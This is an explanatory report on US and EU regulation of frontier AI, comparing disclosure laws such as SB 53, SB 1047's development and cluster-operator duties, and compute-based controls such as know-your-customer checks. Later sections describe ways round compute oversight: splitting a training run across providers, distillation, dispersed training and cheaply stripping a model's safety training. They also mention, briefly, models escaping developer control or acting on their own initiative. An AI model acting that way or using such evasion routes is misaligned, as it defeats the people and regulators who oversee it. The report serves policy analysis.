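# Disclosure laws or direct rules for frontier AI: regulating what developers report, how models are built, and who supplies the computing power

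## What disclosure laws, development rules and cloud rules each regulate

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have sought to lower the chance that such a model contributes to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Their laws and bills contain three kinds of duty. Disclosure laws require developers to publish or report their safety practices, risk assessments and incidents, without prescribing the practices themselves. Development rules govern how a developer builds, tests, secures or releases a model. Cloud rules put duties on compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power used to train and run models. Development rules and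 cloud rules are both direct regulation because they govern what a company may do, not only what it must reveal.

California's legislature combined development rules and cloud rules in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The federal government followed with a cloud rule in November 2026. How companies make these models determines what each kind of law can regulate. That in turn explains why disclosure came first in California and determines whether it is enough.

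### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network whose parameters, or weights, are a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts the next token. The computer calculates this prediction in a forward pass. It then runs a backward pass to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. After trillions of tokens, the developer usually adds fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

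Building and deploying a frontier AI model involves several companies. A chip maker such as Nvidia designs the processors, and a specialised factory, called a foundry, makes them. A compute provider installs thousands of them in data centres and rents them out. The developer trains the model, and a deployer uses it in a product, such as a bank's customer service line. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops models.

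### Counting the computation

Most of these laws need a way to single out the few models at the frontier, and most use the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind a chip performs. (The plural is also FLOP here. Confusingly, chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which measures speed.) The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the usual approximation for large language models:

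C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and a backward pass takes about four, which gives the factor of six.

Alder, a hypothetical Californian developer with revenue of $800 million last year, plans a model with 10^12 (a trillion) parameters and 1.67 × 10^13 training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. A small language model in the Commission's worked examples, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much.

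The same total can also be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of one half. On those figures, Alder would need 25,000 H100s for about 94 days. A regulator can therefore check a developer's account of its model against a cloud company's record of chip hours.

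Neither method is exact, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. The total includes computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing and exploratory experiments that produce only knowledge for the researchers.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies. California's is 10^26 FLOP. In the European Union, the threshold for presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" is 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all. The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more computation tend to perform better. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds simple and clean, "albeit imprecise".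 Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training computation correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper also concedes that training computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, and so recommends it only as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely.

### Disclosure laws: rules on information

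Alder's planned training run puts it just over California's compute threshold, and any later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Its revenue also exceeds $500 million, so SB 53 classes it as a "large frontier developer". The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the duties on Alder itself. Alder must write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases the model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. If a critical safety incident occurs, it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

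Alder breaks SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. This last duty goes somewhat beyond disclosure, because the Attorney General can enforce promises that Alder might once have dropped without consequence. But Alder writes the framework, and although SB 53 lists subjects it must cover, from cybersecurity to the internal use of models, the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A release that most experts would think reckless does not itself break the law if Alder's framework allows it and Alder reports the risks honestly.

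California's regulator therefore needs to know only whether the law covers Alder and whether Alder's statements are true, and does not need its own view of how to train a model safely.

It can be hard to tell even which models a disclosure law covers. In commentaries on SB 53, the United States Studies Centre counted three models above the law's thresholds, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counted none above 10^26 FLOP. It is unlikely that both are right, and the most likely explanation is that outsiders have to estimate figures that developers do not publish. Checking whether a safety report is true is even harder. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and it relies partly on employees, whom it protects from retaliation when they report serious dangers or violations.

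### Development rules: rules on conduct

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required Alder to meet several conditions before it began training. Alder would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, have the means to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

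A company can break a development rule even if it discloses everything truthfully. Suppose Alder announces that its model gives useful help with nerve agents and that its safeguards stop only half of such requests. That announcement would satisfy a pure disclosure law, but SB 1047 would very probably have required Alder to hold the model back.

The state then has to do far more, because someone must decide which risks are unreasonable. The Attorney General, and eventually a court, would have needed to judge whether Alder's tests could detect the danger and whether its safeguards were good enough. The bill would have helped somewhat, since it made a comparison with similar developers' protocols relevant to whether Alder had taken reasonable care, and it required a yearly independent audit. The Attorney General and the court would still have needed to make technical judgements in a field where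 testing methods are unsettled.

The labels describe duties, and a single statute can contain more than one kind. SB 1047 also required developers to publish a redacted protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours, which are disclosure duties.

SB 1047 did not regulate model architecture, although people sometimes describe development rules that way. To an engineer, architecture means the design of the neural network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and which operations they perform. The bill's "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy under the developer's control, which a developer could do by cutting off the servers. Its other duties concerned testing, security and release, so Alder could have used any network design. The European Commission's guidelines call the parameters-and-tokens formula the "architecture-based approach", but there the term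 refers to a method of counting.

Some enacted laws go further than SB 53 in regulating conduct. EU law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, maintain robust cybersecurity, and report serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The mitigation and security duties apply whatever a developer publishes. China's regime is more prescriptive still in Brookings' account, with algorithm registration, content moderation and, for some models, security assessments. None of the duties in these summaries specifies a neural network's architecture. A statute somewhere may yet do so, but the dispute over SB 1047 and SB 53 was not about architecture.

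### Cloud rules: rules on an intermediary

A cloud rule can affect Alder without requiring it to file anything with the government, because the duty falls on the company that supplies the computing power. Under SB 1047, whoever operated a large computing cluster would have had to record Alder's identity, means of payment and business purpose once Alder used enough capacity to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to assess whether Alder meant to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the resources Alder was using. Lawyers call such checks know-your-customer duties, a term familiar from banking. They would have applied only where there was a customer, so a developer that trained in its own data centre would have faced the development rules but not these checks.

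The federal rule of November 2026 is instead meant to stop companies from certain countries from renting computing power abroad on chips that they may not freely buy. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

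If Alder rents its 25,000 chips from a data centre in Norway, it does not trigger this licence requirement, because it is a Californian company with no foreign parent. If a Shanghai company then bought Alder halfway through the training run, the data centre's operator would need a licence to continue, even though the chips, model and contract had not changed, because the rule also covers changes of use after export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale.

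A supplier breaks the rule by supplying the wrong customer without permission, however carefully that customer tests its models. The regulator has to know who owns the customer and how much capacity it receives, and it gets much of this information second-hand. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own clients. They must also treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign to resolve before they ship. The rule takes little account of what the customer is building. The main exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, which need no licence under this control.

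### Compute as a filter and compute as the thing controlled

SB 53 and the federal rule both contain a number for computing power, but they use it for different purposes. SB 53 uses it to determine who has to report. The law allows Alder to train its next model with ten times as much computation, provided it publishes the required information. SB 1047 also used its threshold to determine which developers had to meet its safety duties. Under the federal rule, the government rations access to computing power itself.

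FLOP measure the total computation in a training run, whereas the federal rule uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip capacity that combines operations per second with the bit length of the numbers involved. Its limit is 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. On the Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than eight years to complete Alder's training run. SB 1047, by contrast, defined a computing cluster by a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The federal limit thus applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch in any useful time, which fits the bureau's stated concern with running advanced models as well as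 training them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low".

Mistakes are also more serious under some of these rules than others. If 10^26 FLOP turns out to be a poor marker of danger, regulators enforcing a disclosure law will receive some needless reports and miss some useful ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts computation as an initial filter for that kind of purpose, but argues against using it directly to make high-stakes decisions and recommends measures of capability and risk for those instead. The federal rule does base a high-stakes decision on computing power, since a supplier above the limit must obtain a licence or turn the customer away. But the rule does not treat 750 chips as dangerous in themselves, because a customer with American owners can rent a hundred times as many from the same data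 centre without triggering this control.

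## Proposals to regulate AI through computing power, from 2023

In 2023 and 2024 a small group of researchers, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued that anyone trying to govern frontier AI can control computing power (often shortened to "compute") more easily than the data, algorithms or people that go into a model. They also worked out in some detail what a cloud company could do for a regulator. The duties that SB 1047 would have put on cluster operators closely resemble their proposals.

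### Why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is a suitable target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by very few firms.

Computing power is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and a lot of electricity and cooling. By one calculation, 20,000 Nvidia H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. Satellites can pick out most data centres of that size, but the images do not show what customers are training there, so a regulator still needs the owner's help.

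"Excludable" means that the owner can stop others from using something. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a customer, and a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. But anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed and memory, whereas there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

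Finally, few firms produce computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres. A government with influence over these three firms has some influence over every frontier developer.

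Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" on all four properties and give no other input a single "high". These ratings are their own judgement. The last property may not endure because, as they point out, export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

The ease of controlling computing power is not by itself a reason for a government to control it. In most industries, the law deals with harmful products and uses and leaves research and development largely alone. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for treating frontier AI differently. First, a finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training required, so once thieves have stolen the weights or a developer has published them, nobody can reliably find every copy. Second, a single use can do harm far away. If a model designs a new pathogen, for example, someone can send the design elsewhere without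 sending the model. During training, by contrast, the model is in a few very large buildings with identifiable owners.

The burden would fall on few companies. The authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. Renting enough of them for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024, which rules out individuals and university laboratories.

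### Checking the customer

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States extend the know-your-customer duties of banks to cloud companies. Besides verifying identities, banks must examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity. A cloud company would do the same for anyone who buys enough computing power to train a frontier model. Microsoft, itself one of the largest cloud companies, had already called for something similar. The scheme has five steps:

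1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
2. The cloud company converts each customer's chip-hours, which it records anyway for billing, into FLOP. It sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the company establishes who it is. It collects proof of incorporation and the names of directors, and traces the beneficial owners, who are the people that ultimately control the customer or own at least a quarter of it. It compares the answers with government registers and asks in broad terms what the computing power is for.
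4. The company compares the customer with risk profiles that the government has drawn up. Warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models needed. The company reports any match to the government.
5. The company goes on monitoring how much the customer uses and keeps records. It cuts off a customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, and the government can order it to suspend a customer that has broken the rules.

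Sastry and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that were the threshold and the 25,000 H100s ran as planned, Alder would set off the first warning after about 9 days and the second after about 15, and would reach the threshold after about 19. In practice the check would come earlier, because renting 25,000 chips involves negotiating with a sales team first.

The banking precedent is only partly encouraging. Egan and Heim report that from 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some customers then began splitting large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. American financial institutions also spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

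Egan and Heim expected a much lighter burden for cloud companies, since only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. That was reasonable in 2023. But they also expected more developers to reach GPT-4's level, so the burden stays light only if the government keeps raising the threshold.

### What a cloud company can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed expanding the cloud company's job from checking identities to four roles. As a securer, it protects the data centre and the models in it from theft. As a record keeper, it stores who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident. As a verifier, it compares what a customer is doing with what they have reported. As an enforcer, it slows down or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

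Cloud companies already do some of this. They keep detailed records for billing and can close an account at any time. Their security is good enough against opportunistic thieves, though Heim and colleagues think it is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Verification is the hardest role, because cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what a company can learn without looking at either.

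| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | An upper limit on the computation | Hardly at all |
| Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
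| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the computation | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the model is and what it learned from | The provider does not see it |

A frontier training run stands out from other computing work because tens of thousands of chips run at a nearly constant load for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI jobs from such signs. On a collection of more than 3,000 jobs, one classifier distinguished ten kinds of model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this result because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and because a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting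 an innocent customer to a regulator.

Computation is "quantifiable," but estimates of it are rough. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. On the European Commission's assumptions, Alder needs 25,000 for 94 days, less than half as many chip-days. Only part of the gap arises because Heim and colleagues assume that the chips reach 34 percent of their peak speed, while the Commission assumes 50 percent. A provider can easily tell a frontier developer from an ordinary customer, but it could not tell from billing records alone whether Alder had used slightly more or slightly less than 10^26 FLOP.

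The last row of the table matters most for a disclosure law. Alder's cloud company could tell California that Alder had trained a very large model and probably owed the state a report. But the company could not confirm that Alder had run the biological-weapons test described in that report, because only Alder's code and data would show that.

Confidential computing might eventually let Alder prove that it had run a particular test without showing anyone the model. Some newer chips can isolate a computation and issue a signed statement about it, but when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

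### The federal reporting duty of 2023 and its end

In October 2023, the same month Egan and Heim published their scheme, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models might help people design weapons even when trained with far less computation. These rules required disclosure but did not forbid any training run.

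The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Under the same authority, owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report where they were and how powerful they were. Alder's 25,000 chips have only about a quarter of that capacity. Their owner would therefore have had nothing to report, even though the cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, and the government would have depended on Alder to report itself. (A separate part of the order, on foreign customers, led to a proposed federal customer-checking rule in January 2024.)

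Heim and colleagues found two weaknesses in these arrangements. The order gave the government no way to verify what developers reported, and no authority to make a cloud company stop a dangerous training run by an American developer. They thought new legislation would probably be necessary.

Congress passed no such law, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He could do so alone because the duty rested on a presidential order. Later that year California put the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP into SB 53, a statute that a governor cannot revoke alone.

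### Licensing a training run

A government that only receives reports can know about a dangerous training run but have no power to stop it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how reporting might develop into licensing. Developers would first have to notify the government before a training run above the compute threshold. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators already do for their plants. Eventually the regulator would have to approve the run before it started, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A second approval, based on independent tests, could come before release.

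Belfield would use the supply of chips to make developers comply, so that a company that refused oversight could not assemble a large enough cluster. To catch undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with something else would fail to respond in time. The auditors would learn that somebody was using the chip, but not what for.

Regulators would act this early because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may have stolen it. But this also makes the regulator's decision very hard, because Alder would have to forecast the capabilities of a model that does not exist, and an official would have to judge whether the forecast was good enough. An unsure official could refuse, which would do Alder great harm, or approve, in which case the licence would add little to a notification. Belfield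 replies that developers already plan and assess such expensive runs carefully, so sharing the assessment would take little extra work. This reply addresses the complaint about paperwork better than it addresses the difficulty of prediction.

Belfield's proposal also relied on the notification duty in Executive Order 14110, which was in force in September 2024 but has since been revoked. An American licensing law would therefore have to create that duty first.

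Other proposals would build licensing into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that stop working when their digital certificate expires, limits on how many chips can communicate at full speed, and training runs that start only when several parties have signed for them. They compare the last idea to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. They call these mechanisms speculative, and warn that a remote off-switch would attract hackers and that veto power could block useful research.

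### Efficiency gains and distillation

All these schemes assume that the most dangerous capabilities need an enormous amount of computation. Belfield says openly that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if that changed, and to some extent it changes every year, as researchers find better training methods. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same capability takes

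C = C₀ / g^t

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, in two years it will take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, a developer with 94 days available would then need about 2,800 H100s in the first case and 700 in the second, compared with Alder's 25,000. The second figure is slightly below the limit in the federal export rule of 2026.

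Both rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the outcome depends on the rate. Researchers have to infer the real rate by comparing older and newer models, and their estimates vary with the models and tests they choose. The difference matters for where a law sets its threshold. At threefold a year, the computing power needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after a little more than two years, and at sixfold after about fifteen months.

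Sastry and colleagues reply that the developers with the largest clusters also benefit from efficiency gains, so the most capable models in any year should still be those that used the most computation. The computation used for notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. At that pace, a frontier of 10^26 FLOP would reach 1.6 × 10^27 in two years, far above the threshold.

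This reply works for dangers that come with being first, such as a capability nobody has seen before, but not for dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a model with the same ability will be no safer two years later, when training it takes a tenth of the computation and many more companies can do so. Lowering the threshold would cover these later models, along with a growing number of harmless ones. Egan and Heim therefore wanted regular reviews that could move the threshold in either direction.

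Disclosure laws with compute thresholds share this weakness. If a competitor matches Alder's model in two years using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and has trained nothing larger, it would not count as a frontier developer under SB 53, regardless of what its model can do.

Distillation further reduces the computation a developer needs. The developer trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a large one, the teacher, and the student acquires part of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Suppose a competitor trains a student with 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of answers from Alder's model. Generating the answers takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in all, and training the student takes another 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the law counts both, the total is about a fortieth of California's threshold.

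A regulator can answer that every student model needs a teacher model, so a law that covers the teacher's developer still covers the source of the capability. The law could require that developer to watch for customers who collect answers on a vast scale. But such a rule governs access to the finished model, and a developer can't monitor that access once it has published the weights.

Some models fall below compute thresholds even without efficiency gains. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP. In 2023, according to Sastry and colleagues, researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments need other policies for cases like these.

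### Reasoning models and computation at the time of use

Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computation. Egan and Heim left it out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues included it, but mainly as a sign of how many copies of a model were running and how fast. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, later made inference more important to the argument. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. Users can therefore get more capability from a model after training has ended by paying for more computation.

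This makes the training total a poorer guide to what a system can do. Laws with compute thresholds capture part of the change, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and SB 53 counts that kind of further training towards its 10^26 FLOP threshold. It does not count the computation that users spend on answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's threshold and Executive Order 14110 do not address this computation either. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. The paper gives no source for these numbers, so they illustrate the loophole without establishing its size.

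Reasoning models also changed what a cloud company would have to look for. Alder's model has 10^12 parameters, so each token it writes takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 10^15 FLOP. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^17, or three to four minutes on a single H100 at the Commission's rates. A billion such answers would take as much computation as the training run. A person who wants one dangerous answer therefore uses far too little computing power to reach any threshold, while a company that serves millions of harmless customers uses a great deal.

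Cloud companies still matter for inference, because anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a large model needs a data centre. But there is no longer a single long, conspicuous training run to check. Customer checks would have to cover an enormous number of small requests, many of them sent by other software, rather than a few companies that sign large contracts.

Ansari looks at twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. But none of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, since a second rater assessed only seven of the twenty and gave the same rating on five. Ansari still keeps training-compute thresholds as a first screen, as Heim and Koessler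 did.

### Split training runs, privacy and developers with their own data centres

A developer could avoid a customer check by splitting its order, much as some bank customers split deposits to avoid reporting rules. If Alder rented about 4,200 chips from each of six cloud companies, each company would record about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP over the 94 days, which is below a threshold set at GPT-4's level. Alder could also use the companies one after another, moving the partly trained model each time.

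Heim and colleagues propose countering the second method by having cloud companies measure a customer's rate of use as well as the total, since a customer with 25,000 chips would cross the threshold within weeks if it stayed. Countering the first method would require cloud companies to compare their records. Egan and Heim point out that US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, and suggest a cryptographic technique that lets two companies see which customers they share without revealing the rest.

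Until now, the difficulty of splitting a training run across distant sites has made large runs somewhat harder to hide from regulators. The chips in a run exchange data constantly, and links between distant sites are much slower than links within a building. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that better methods could let a developer spread one run over many smaller data centres, which would be harder to find. They thought that training on large numbers of scattered gaming processors was not yet feasible, and that even a dispersed frontier run would still be enormously expensive, though a rich developer that wanted to stay hidden could afford it.

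Customers also have reason to worry about privacy. Records of computing use can expose trade secrets, such as how much a developer spent on a model, and a government archive of these records would be an obvious target for spies. The researchers answer that the checks would apply only to a few large companies, not to consumers, and would use information that cloud companies already hold. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

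Foreign customers may find this less convincing. Heim and colleagues themselves mention a 2022 order that required Microsoft to give the US government access to at least 42,000 accounts. If foreign customers move to providers in countries without checks, the scheme will no longer cover the customers it most needs to monitor. They therefore think the scheme needs international agreement to last, and they admit that some governments may prefer to attract the business.

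The hardest case is a developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, because the cloud company and the customer are the same firm. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. The researchers warn that partners like these have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit when the model advances quickly.

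They propose to treat a company's internal use like a sale to a customer, and to add outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. A public register of who owns advanced chips would help inspectors find undeclared clusters. Egan and Heim thought that the US government would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house computing. With these additions, the state would inspect the developer directly instead of relying mainly on checks by an independent supplier, and it would need much of the technical expertise that the cloud company was supposed to provide.

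## California's SB 1047: rules for developers and cluster operators, and the veto of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, four months after Egan and Heim published their scheme for checking cloud customers. His bill combined a reduced version of that scheme with safety duties for developers. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions. The Assembly passed the last version on 28 August, by 48 votes to 16 in the California Legislature's final count, and the Senate passed it the next day by 30 to 9. Some well-known objections to SB 1047 concern clauses that lawmakers had removed by then.

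### Which models the final bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A state agency could change the two FLOP thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from yearly inflation adjustments.

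The price of cloud computing could therefore have decided whether the bill covered Alder. Its run of 25,000 chips for 94 days comes to 56.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $113 million, and Alder has to comply. Below about $1.77, the same run costs less than $100 million, and Alder has no duties under the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, was very confident that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by 2027. After that, the agency could have raised the threshold for coverage, but lowering it would have had no effect.

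The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

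### What a developer had to do

The bill would have required Alder to write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to describe protections that would satisfy Alder's duty of care if they worked, and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether Alder had followed them. It also had to include a testing procedure that accounted for what might happen after someone fine-tuned the model or gave it new tools. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying out the protocol, and Alder had to review it every year. The bill prescribed no particular tests. Developers had to "consider" guidance from state and federal agencies but did not have to follow it.

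Alder also had to be able to shut the model down promptly, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on the model. The bill let Alder set the conditions for a shutdown, but required Alder to describe them in the protocol.

The bill would have required developers to take reasonable precautions against theft and misuse of their models, including by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers such as state-backed hackers). Heim and colleagues doubted that even cloud companies could keep such attackers out, so a court might have had to decide which precautions were reasonable even if none would be enough.

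After training, Alder would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to it. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill would have barred Alder from releasing it, or from using it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. Alder's engineers could not, for instance, have used such a model to write the company's software.

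The duties continued after release. The yearly audits were to begin in 2026, and Alder had to publish a redacted copy of each auditor's report. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Alder also had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe one had occurred. Reportable incidents included stolen weights, a serious failure of controls and a model acting on its own initiative, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

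### Penalties, and the claim of strict liability

The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and the fine for later violations at 30 percent. At the price assumed above, Alder's first fine could have reached about $11 million, or 1.4 percent of its annual revenue, and a later one about $34 million. A court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages.

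The Attorney General could have sought these fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. An injury to one person would have been enough. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to comply before anyone was harmed. In both respects, the amended bill was broader than Brookings's description, which said the Attorney General could sue only at the stage of critical harm.

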